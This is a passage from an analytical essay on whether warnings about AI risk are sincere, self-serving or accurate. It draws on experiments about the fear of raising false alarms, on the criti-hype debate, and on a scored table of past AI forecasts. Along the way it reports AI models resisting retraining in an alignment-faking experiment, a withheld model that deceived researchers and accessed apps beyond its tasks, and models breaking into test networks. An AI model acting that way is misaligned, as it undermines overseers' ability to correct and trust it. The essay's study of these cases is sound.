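Another reader of *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* pointed to counter-terrorism, where officials monitor threats continuously and agree in advance what to do at each level of alert. The same approach would suit a danger whose probability nobody can estimate precisely. Compulsory incident reports and safety tests are a small enough burden to be justified at a low probability, provided they reduce the risk at all. A long pause would require either a higher probability or better evidence that it would work.

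## What people who warn stand to gain and lose

Under the cost-loss rule, an expert who sees a 5% chance of a catastrophe should often raise the alarm. But 19 times out of 20 the catastrophe won't come, and people will remember who predicted it. The rule accounts for the burden on everyone who responds, but not for this damage to the expert's reputation. Many critics of the AI companies suspect that the companies, by contrast, gain more than they lose by raising the alarm.

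### The pressure to stay silent

In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) tested whether the fear of looking alarmist keeps people quiet. They ran ten studies with a total of 5,342 participants, and in most of the studies they asked people to imagine knowing about a danger.

In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, which would save millions of lives if the virus came and be wasted if it didn't. Half the participants would warn under their own names and half would stay anonymous. The researchers told everyone that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who had to give their names averaged 4.56 for willingness to warn and 4.12 for worry about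 blame, compared with 5.25 and 2.90 for those who stayed anonymous.

People who warn of a danger have most reason to fear blame when it is unlikely, because they will probably turn out to be wrong. In a study testing this, 539 Americans imagined either a 1% chance that a storm would kill 100 million people or a 99% chance that it would kill one million. The expected number of deaths is about a million in both cases. Those who imagined the unlikely storm worried more about blame (4.39 against 3.65) and were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously (3.67 against 3.24). For both storms, the 381 people in a Chinese sample were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity.

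Officials and AI researchers showed the same pattern. The officials were 498 elected local policymakers in the United States, who considered either a 1% chance of their municipality losing $100 million in revenue or a 99% chance of it losing $1 million. They leaned further towards warning of the loss in an anonymous newspaper article when it was unlikely, though only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The AI researchers were 500 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They considered two risks from AI that were equally important to prepare for, one severe but unlikely and the other moderate but likely, and worried more about criticism for warning of the unlikely one (3.56 against 2.96).

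People who warn seem right to fear being blamed for a false alarm. When Caviola and colleagues asked judges and lawyers to assess somebody's decision to warn, they found it less justifiable if the danger had not materialised, even though the warner could not have known that in advance. Psychologists call this outcome bias, which judges and lawyers are supposed to be good at avoiding.

People were more reluctant to warn when they would be the only one to do so or had no objective evidence to point to. An astronomer who warns about an asteroid can let everyone look through the telescope, and nobody will blame her much if it misses. The people who warned about extinction from AI in the 2000s were few and had no such evidence. Warning became easier later because Hinton and others had already done it, and because a joint statement spreads the blame over hundreds of signatories.

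The researchers also simulated how warnings spread through a group of experts. Those who think the danger very likely, or who don't much mind criticism, speak first, which makes it easier for more hesitant colleagues to follow. If real experts behave like this, the first people to warn about any risk will tend to be more confident than the average worried expert. That may be partly why people who warn about AI have a reputation for exaggeration, although nobody has tested this.

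None of the participants had a real warning to give, so the studies are evidence about what people expect to feel. The effect is also modest. Participants who had to give their names were less willing to warn, but they still scored above the middle of the scale. The studies also appeared in 2024, and after the autumn of 2026 an AI researcher at a company like Anthropic may feel more pressure to sound worried than to sound calm.

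The researchers' main remedy is to let experts warn anonymously. An institution would publish each expert's estimate, reasons, qualifications and type of employer, but withhold the name. This should bring out more warnings, but the experiments overstate the benefit, because participants knew that decision-makers would take anonymous warnings seriously, and real decision-makers might not. Anonymity would also work against Grace's proposal to keep track records, because nobody can score the past predictions of an unnamed person. A second suggestion, which avoids both problems, is for institutions to regularly ask their experts to list every danger they can think of, including unlikely ones. An expert who names a danger is then only answering the question.

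### Speaking early or saving credibility

People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about when to warn the public. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies risks from AI at the University of Cambridge, worried in 2023 that the campaign to raise awareness had succeeded too early. He thought that AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, while the public was hearing an urgent message. He imagined a 2028 in which AI had brought benefits, along with the ordinary harms that critics of the industry had predicted, but nothing close to extinction had happened. People would remember the alarm of 2023 as silly, and the politicians who had staked their reputations on it would be embarrassed. Campaigners would then find it hardest to get support just as the real danger was beginning and they needed it most.

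He wanted people who warned about AI to admit that nobody knew when such AI would arrive, and to explain why the work had to start anyway. He also advised them not to pick fights with researchers who study AI's present harms, partly because those researchers would probably look right in five years. The two groups already wanted many of the same things, such as outside evaluation of AI systems and legal liability for the companies that make them.

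One reader replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody in 2033 would laugh at people who had worried in 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument and thought it plausible, even likely. Another reader expected that as AI improved, people who found it useful and apparently harmless would instead decide that the worriers had tried to hold back something wonderful. Otherwise, this reader thought, the public would turn against AI over lost jobs and misinformation, and governments would restrict products while research on more dangerous systems continued.

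The first reply has held up best so far. AI has improved very quickly, and Coxon reached a far larger audience in 2026 than Leike had in 2024. The idea that opposition would come from other grievances also looks partly right, if Fortune is correct that anger about AI and its data centres made that audience receptive. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2028 has not arrived, and many people now associate extinction with 2030, so the embarrassment he feared may just come a few years later than he imagined.

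A related problem is whether to warn about a small danger that could be an early form of a large one. *Should we cry “wolf”?*, an online discussion of AI risk, illustrates this with shepherds who have spotted a wolf the size of a chihuahua. The case for keeping quiet is that villagers who hear "wolf" will expect a big one, decide the shepherds lied and stay at home next time. The animal might also turn out to be an odd-looking duck. And if it bites somebody's fingers, the villagers may work out for themselves that wolves are dangerous.

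On the other hand, people who ignore a small danger from AI may go on to ignore increasingly large ones. If they respond to a small danger, they will know how to respond again. If nobody responds, those who gave the warning can cite that failure when they ask for proper safeguards. Some also worry that advanced AI systems could hide what they can do, making a large danger look small.

One reader changed the story to fit AI better. In this version, the villagers are raising the wolf cubs themselves, showing them off at fairs and looking forward to their help with the sheep, and people's worry is that shepherds will lose their jobs. Another reader objected that some of the arguments treat "wolf" as a word to choose for its effect on the villagers, whether or not it describes the animal. Shepherds who talk like that lose the villagers' trust and get worse at describing the situation to each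 other. A third reader would simply shout that it was time to prepare for a real wolf.

That last suggestion is the most useful, because it means campaigners don't have to choose between staying silent and describing the danger falsely. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was a small wolf in this sense. A campaigner can say what the models did, that nobody died, and why stronger models might do worse. Listeners can check the first two and argue about the third, and if the danger never grows, the campaigner will have said nothing false.

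### Hedged warnings and urgent ones

Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice to stress uncertainty has a political drawback. When AI safety advocates debated the crying-wolf charge in early 2025, one of them argued that nobody gets urgent political action with heavily qualified language. Politicians and voters are used to plain statements, and they treat "it might happen, perhaps in ten years" as a reason to deal with something else first. On this view, overconfidence damages credibility mainly among technical people, who no longer decide what happens.

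Caviola and colleagues found some evidence that hedging helps the person who warns. When a danger didn't materialise, participants trusted the warner more and blamed them less if the warner had said how unlikely it was. This shows that stating a probability protects a warner's reputation afterwards, but not that it makes people act on the warning beforehand, which is what the advocate of plain language cares about. LeClerc and Joslyn's students did follow advice more closely when it came with a probability of frost, but they were deciding whether to salt imaginary roads, which takes much less political will than restricting an industry.

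The two sides may be arguing about different kinds of hedge. A busy minister can safely ignore a vague one, such as "We can't rule out that AI will cause extinction." A numerical estimate also expresses uncertainty but can still cause alarm, as "More than 10% within the next decade" did for millions of people.

The same advocate put the chance of catastrophe at about 90% if anyone builds superintelligence, and had noticed that many people will accept a 10% risk of extinction in exchange for the benefits, while hardly anyone will accept 90%. Somebody who believes the 90% figure is being honest when they give an urgent warning. The advocate was prepared to be called a boy who cried wolf if humanity survived, and pointed out that outcomes with a one-in-ten chance, as survival would be on this estimate, do happen. But somebody who believes 10% and says 90% because it is more persuasive is lying,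 as the boy in the fable did, and a decade without catastrophe would damage their credibility much more than that of a sincere believer.

Leaving out context can mislead people even when no number is false. In December 2024 researchers reported an experiment in which they told a Claude model that they would retrain it in a way that conflicted with its values, and the model sometimes tried to resist. A campaigning account on X announced that Claude had tried to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and that readers and everyone they loved might soon be dead. One of the researchers complained that the post implied an escape attempt outside an experiment. The account's defenders answered that it had quoted the researchers almost word for word and that every summary leaves something out. That is a poor defence, because the post left out that the researchers had set up the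 situation, which most readers would want to know before they panicked.

### The charge that alarm pays

Campaigners mostly have credibility to lose. Companies also have products to sell, and warnings can add to the hype about them. *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* credits the word "criti-hype" to Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, who complained in 2021 about critical writing that "is parasitic upon and even inflates hype". Vinsel noticed that entrepreneurs and their publicists make dramatic claims about AI, self-driving cars or cryptocurrencies, and that some critics accept those claims but present the promised benefits as dangers. His targets were these critics, who could be entirely sincere and have nothing to gain from a company's success.

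Vinsel uses the word for the mistake of believing a salesman's claims about what a product can do. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones uses it for the "hyperbolic self-criticism" of people who work in the industry. He suspects that a share sale may be the reason for a new prediction of catastrophe, and that companies ask for regulation to burden their smaller rivals. Even so, he calls the threat "very real", and mentions AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure. He objects that inflated predictions make it harder to tell which dangers deserve attention.

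Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that examines automated decision-making, offers the fullest account of how the alarm might benefit AI companies. He compares them with the cigarette makers and notes that even the nuclear industry, which had real catastrophes to worry about, always minimised the risk. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. He argues that talk of extinction made those harms look small and suggested that only the makers of AI could control it. He adds that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023, von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed for themselves.

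The sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT came out between the old policy documents and von der Leyen's speech, and Swoboda and colleagues think it set off much of the worry about extinction. If companies had raised the alarm to escape the AI Act, we would also expect the Act to have shrunk, but it expanded. The Commission's 2021 draft had no specific duties for makers of general-purpose models. The law that the EU passed in 2024 added a chapter of them, with extra duties for models that could pose "systemic risk".

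Kayser-Bril also notes that Elon Musk and other executives signed the March 2023 call for a pause and then didn't pause. The criticism of Musk is fair, because he founded a new AI company that same year. It is weaker against the other laboratories, because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had not signed the letter. Kayser-Bril also draws a comparison with the hyperloop, a system of passenger capsules that nobody has built, which Musk promoted to stop a high-speed railway in California. But California started building the railway two years later. Kayser-Bril doubts that AI executives met in secret to plan anything, as the cigarette makers did. He thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

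Marcus argues that ten years of "Doomer" talk, whatever the motives behind it, have made the leading AI companies "wealthier and more powerful", because investors give them billions more each time somebody says that AI will kill everyone. He adds that the people who warn have attracted perhaps close to a billion dollars for their own work without demonstrating a solution to the alignment problem.

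He gives no figures to connect warnings with investment, and the link is hard to believe as he states it. Nvidia became one of the most valuable companies in the world under a chief executive who dismisses talk of extinction. Investors had a simpler reason to fund AI, since it worked and people bought it. But an older version of the claim has good support. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI, had helped DeepMind find funding when few took the idea seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI in part over safety. People who feared superintelligence helped create the companies now racing to build it, mostly by convincing talented people that it was possible and that somebody careful should build it first.

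This result is awkward for people who warn and is unrelated to marketing. Yudkowsky did not want those companies to exist.

### What the alarm has cost

If warnings were only publicity, we would expect companies not to sacrifice much to make them. Several events in the autumn of 2026 are evidence that the warnings are sincere, but each is weaker evidence than it first appears.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had expected to launch it in October as a major improvement at working without human help. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond its assigned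 tasks.

The cancellation shows that safety tests can stop a release at OpenAI, but it reveals little about what the company's leaders believe about human survival. A company that cared only about sales might have released the model, but OpenAI still had new models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more the week before. A model that lies to its users and opens apps without permission is also a bad product and a legal risk, so a manager who thought extinction was nonsense could have made the same decision.

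The antitrust suit is a clearer case of a warning that got companies into trouble. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of all such subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their allegation that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs say subscribers would then get less for their money. As evidence of earlier coordination, they cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a global slowdown.

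The plaintiffs object to rival companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. They do not object if one company slows down alone, or if the companies ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also framed AI as a threat, saying that it "could kill us all" if profit-making companies control safety through private agreements.

Amodei anticipated the legal problem, and in his essay he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for one. The request met a hostile reception in Washington, where Republican senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

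An executive who wanted only publicity could have warned of extinction without proposing anything that risked a lawsuit, so the suit is some evidence of sincerity. But a cartel would also want an agreement to compete less. Training AI models is enormously expensive, and if every rival slowed down together, they could all save money without losing customers to each other. The plaintiffs' complaint rests on this possibility. Because the companies could have profited from the proposal, nobody can infer their motive from it alone. A company that slowed down by itself would give much better evidence of sincerity, since it would bear the whole loss.

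The subpoenas in October had a different origin. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October. The commission wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and planned to make executives testify. The demands came exactly a month after President Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. Also on 14 October, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

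The commission was responding to models that had broken into other people's systems, and the states accused OpenAI of making its product sound too safe, so neither action punished anybody for predicting extinction. But the investigation did make it riskier to be open about accidents, because the companies had disclosed many of these incidents themselves. Other companies may decide to disclose less, much as the participants in Caviola's studies preferred not to be named.

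Individuals have lost more clearly than companies by warning about AI. Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic when he resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he couldn't have counted on that. People who leave like this may gain attention and a new career, though it is an unlikely way to get rich. Their sacrifices are good evidence that they meant what they said, but not evidence about the sincerity of the executives who stayed, whom Coxon criticised for carrying on.

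### Motive and truth

Thomas Edison had invested heavily in direct current when he campaigned against his rival George Westinghouse's alternating current in the 1880s, so he had an obvious interest in frightening people. But he seems to have believed what he said, and high-voltage wires did kill people. In 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in front of a New York crowd when a telegraph wire that should have been harmless carried a deadly current. Edison still exaggerated, since the world went on to use alternating current fairly safely, but a New Yorker could not have worked out from his motive which of his claims to believe.

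Unlike Edison, who warned about a competitor's product, the AI executives warn about their own. This is much rarer and harder to explain as salesmanship. It could still be salesmanship, because a buyer may infer that a machine capable of ending the world is also capable of routine work such as accounting.

Motive does affect how much a listener should learn from the mere fact that somebody has raised an alarm. Suppose she starts with a 10% belief that a danger is real. An independent expert would warn her 80% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. A company that gains from alarm would also warn her 80% of the time if the danger is real, but 60% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, her belief after each warning should be:

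after the expert's warning = (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = about 47%

after the company's warning = (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) = about 13%

The company's warning is much weaker evidence, but it doesn't lower her estimate of the risk. Even if the company would say the same thing regardless of the facts, her estimate stays at 10%. Critics who show that a warning is self-serving therefore give a reason to ignore the speaker's authority, but not to think the danger is smaller. Any arguments and test results the speaker offers still have to be judged on their merits.

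Marcus has changed his view of whether the warnings are sincere. According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he asked of people who build AI systems and warn about extinction, "why are you working on this at all?" It is a good question, but sincere people and cynics can both answer that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. By September 2026 he thought that at least some companies really believed the warnings, and he found it terrifying that they had talked themselves into continuing.

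Better evidence would come from comparing what executives say in public with what they say in private. If the alarm is publicity, they should sound calmer in private. Coxon reported the reverse, writing that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and that he had heard the same people express fear. This is one former employee's account, but documents could confirm or refute it. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced the tobacco companies to release internal papers, which showed that they had known about the harm from smoking while publicly calling for more research.

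Lobbying is another good test of sincerity, because a company that only wants to appear concerned will support regulation in general but oppose particular bills. OpenAI has done both. In 2023 Altman signed the extinction statement and asked the Senate for regulation, but in 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should handle the matter. Anthropic criticised the first version of the bill but said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have been a poor way to burden small rivals. OpenAI's opposition suggests that Altman's warnings don't reliably show what his company will accept, but it doesn't prove he was insincere in 2023, since a person can fear extinction and still dislike a bill.

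Researchers could also check whether companies' warnings cluster before fundraising rounds and share sales, and whether the speakers tell investors the same things they tell legislators. Risk warnings in a share prospectus would be of limited use, because lawyers include every danger they can think of to protect the company from lawsuits. Emails and minutes would be more revealing. The Federal Trade Commission has asked for marketing materials as well as safety records, so its investigators may be able to compare the two, although they don't have to publish what they find.

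## How past warnings about AI have turned out

A forecast with a date can be checked without judging the forecaster's motives. The website AI Forecast Ledger logs prominent predictions about AI and grades them when they fall due. By mid-August 2026, its editors had settled five of the 12 predictions in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and marked four as missed. Hinton had said AI would make radiologists obsolete, Amodei that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one correct prediction was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025.

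All four failed predictions overestimated how quickly AI would advance, which looks bad for people who say superintelligence is close. But the editors pick what they call the "loudest" predictions, which are probably more extreme than average, and most of the failed ones were closer to boasts than to warnings.

### A scored record

The table below applies the same standard to warnings and to sceptics' forecasts. A forecast counts as right or wrong only if it was specific enough to check and either its deadline has passed or the event has happened. A request or a statement of priorities is too vague to score, however alarming it sounds.

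| Who and when | Wording | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology able to destroy the planet: "My own guess would be no later than 2010" | 2010 | Nobody has built it | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His team's AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020" | 2020 | The team built no such AI | Wrong |
| Geoffrey Hinton, November 2016 | "People should stop training radiologists now", because AI would do better in five years, or perhaps ten | 2021 or 2026 | Radiologists are in demand and well paid | Wrong |
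| OpenAI, February 2019 | Withheld GPT-2 "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology" | None | No strong evidence of misuse nine months later | Too vague to score |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" | None | Companies did not pause | Too vague to score |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | None | Humanity survives | Too vague to score |
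| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | During 2027, AI systems improve "to eclipsing all humans at all tasks" | End of 2027 | Behind schedule in 2025, then a sharp speed-up | Still open |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | One to five years | US unemployment is 4.0% | Still open |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws | Immediate | British government tests agree | Right |
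| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" | March to September 2027 | Not yet due | Still open |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained on text will never learn that objects on a table move when the table does | Never | Chatbots could explain it by 2023 | Wrong |
| Gary Marcus, March 2022 | "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" | None | AI has improved enormously | Too vague to score |
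| Superforecasters, 2022 | A 2.3% chance of AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 | End of 2025 | It happened in July 2025 | Wrong |

The warnings that missed their deadlines all expected a technology too early, and the sceptics who were wrong all expected AI to improve too slowly. These 13 forecasts are ones people still argue about, so they aren't a fair sample and can't be used to calculate either side's success rate.

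### Deadlines that passed

The best-known review of an individual's record is Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's near-certainty about extinction more weight than the view of anyone else who has thought hard about the subject.

Garfinkel's clearest example is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. In an essay he last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky expected it by 2010 and thought it virtually certain that somebody would misuse it, which by default would cause human extinction. As Garfinkel understands it, this fear was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its first aim was to build superintelligence quickly, because its founders saw no other way to control nanotechnology. If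 Garfinkel is right, a false alarm about nanotechnology led people to hurry towards superintelligence, which Yudkowsky now considers deadlier.

Yudkowsky was about 20 when he wrote the essay, and he has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. The 2001 forecast of superhuman AI was also described as "only a guess" and depended on funding. Garfinkel replies that 20 isn't all that young, and that Yudkowsky's old belief closely resembles his present one, since both are beliefs that a technology just emerging is very likely to cause doom.

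He also goes back to a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with little computing power writing an AI that could rewrite its own code, and suggested that the world's economic output might then grow by a factor of 10 to the power of 20 in little more than a week. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data. AI has since developed much more as Hanson expected, using enormous data centres and vast amounts of text. But AI does now speed up AI research, so Yudkowsky was right about one important part of his scenario, though wrong about its scale and setting.

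Garfinkel calls his examples "cherry-picked" and writes that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. They can therefore show that Yudkowsky has been badly overconfident at least twice, but not how often he is wrong. Garfinkel still thinks the risk from AI deserves extremely serious attention.

Hinton's failed prediction is easier to judge because he gave a date and named a profession. Kawthalkar's *Should I have become a radiologist?* dates the remark to 24 November 2016. A longer version quoted in Inside Story includes the hedge "It might be ten years", and that period ended in November 2026. American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

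Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do better than radiologists from his recommendation to stop training them. Even if AI could read many scans as well as a doctor, the recommendation might not be sensible, because radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, perform procedures and talk to other doctors. Hinton seems to have overestimated how much of the job consists of reading images. This matters only a little for his view of extinction, because someone can be poor at predicting how hospitals will use a machine but good at predicting what it will be able to do.

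Some people acted on this false alarm. A young doctor writing in The New Republic knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions, and eight years later the country had its largest shortage of radiologists ever. Those few decisions can't explain the shortage, but if medical schools and hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, patients would now be waiting much longer for a diagnosis.

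### A model too dangerous to release

Critics often cite GPT-2 as the first time an AI company cried wolf. This language model was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could write a page or more of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version. It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts, and spam or phishing as possible misuses. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

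OpenAI then released larger versions in May, August and November 2019. Meanwhile, outsiders were copying the work. One independent researcher announced that he had replicated the model and would publish it in defiance of the company, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also reported that people found the model's text convincing, rating its credibility 6.91 out of 10, and that outside researchers had adapted the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

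Nine months without apparent misuse were a weak test of the warning, because the strongest version wasn't officially available during that time. OpenAI also acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. People have since used more capable models for all four purposes on the list, and OpenAI regularly reports banning accounts for such uses. The concern was therefore sound, but it was several years early when applied to GPT-2.

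OpenAI never suggested that GPT-2 could threaten humanity, so critics who cite it as a failed warning of catastrophe have misremembered the warning. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made a fairer criticism in MIT Technology Review. He applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The precaution delayed a research tool by nine months, a small burden, but people still cite the publicity seven years later as an example of AI companies exaggerating.

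People also remember some proposals for regulation as failed predictions. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, recommended strict controls on models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 calculations, saying these could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already published a model above the lower limit, and it caused no catastrophe. The Future Society hadn't predicted one, so its report wasn't strictly a false alarm. But it set the threshold too low, and a legislator who remembers that has some reason to be wary of the next one.

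### Jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The one-year mark has passed, and the five-year mark is May 2030. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts US unemployment at 4.0%, so the rate would have to more than double in three and a half years to reach the low end of Amodei's range.

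National unemployment is a poor early test, though, because entry-level office workers are a small part of the workforce. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a Stanford study which found that employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 19% relative to occupations that AI affects less. These young workers are the group Amodei was worried about. The figure compares two groups, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these jobs have disappeared. Higher interest rates or earlier overhiring by technology firms could also explain some of the gap.

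It is too early to judge the warning, though its first half looks more plausible than its second. Amodei said only that AI "could" do this. If unemployment never reaches 10%, he can say he described a possibility, and his critics will reasonably reply that he chose a frightening number.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The most detailed warning that gives dates is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo is the researcher who risked his shares when he left OpenAI, and Eli Lifland has one of the best records in competitive forecasting. The scenario describes a fictional company whose AI takes over the company's AI research during 2027 and soon surpasses people at everything. In one of its two endings, AI destroys humanity.

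Newspapers treated 2027 as a firm prediction, but the authors had called it the most likely year. That is different from the median, the date by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening. Suppose somebody gives AI of this kind a 15% chance of arriving before 2027, a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, and a 60% chance spread over the following decades. The most likely single year is then 2027, yet there is a 60% chance that the year will end without such AI.

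This table shows when the two men expected AI to match or surpass top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The dates are medians, and those for April 2026 are approximate.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
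| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

When Kokotajlo pushed his forecast back by about two years, to 2030, journalists reported it as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old most likely year with a new median, which makes the change in the forecast look bigger than it was.

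In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario. They found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The scenario predicted that the best AI would score 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. They also admitted an error in a graph they had shared of AI's coding progress.

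Forecasters who grade their own predictions may be too lenient. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged "fairly accurate" their prediction that AI systems in 2025 would function more like employees, while the AI Forecast Ledger marked Altman's very similar prediction as a miss. Whether agents "joined the workforce" in 2025 depends on how many agents would have to be working, and what work they would have to do, for the prediction to count as true.

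The scenario's claims for late 2026 have had mixed results. Its authors expected the stock market to rise 30% over the year. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, stood at 24,187 on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). That is only about 4% above its level at the start of the year. Their forecast that the leading AI company would earn $35 billion in 2026 looks too low, because AI Forecast Ledger cites a report that Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $65 billion in July. They also expected turmoil in the job market for junior programmers, which fits the Stanford finding.

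The forecasters then reversed direction. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved their dates about a year and a half earlier because AI agents were improving at programming faster than expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little in August. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said they now expected AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

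The main reason was an estimate by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up was under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

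The *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later and published their reasons, which is to their credit. If they had only ever postponed, they would look like preachers whose apocalypse never comes. But the surprise in November shows that their August model produced overconfident forecasts, and the new dates depend heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. They also want a pause in AI development, so they aren't neutral about how people use the forecast. The January headlines now look premature, and it would also be premature to declare *AI 2027* vindicated before the end of 2027.

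### Agents in other people's systems

Some warnings have come true within the past year. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. That same month the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. By December, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. These results show that Anthropic wasn't making up the model's hacking ability to sell a product, though a sceptic could easily have taken the restriction for another GPT-2. They don't show that a model could defeat a well-guarded company, because the tests had no active defenders and a setup error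 gave the models extra access at the start.

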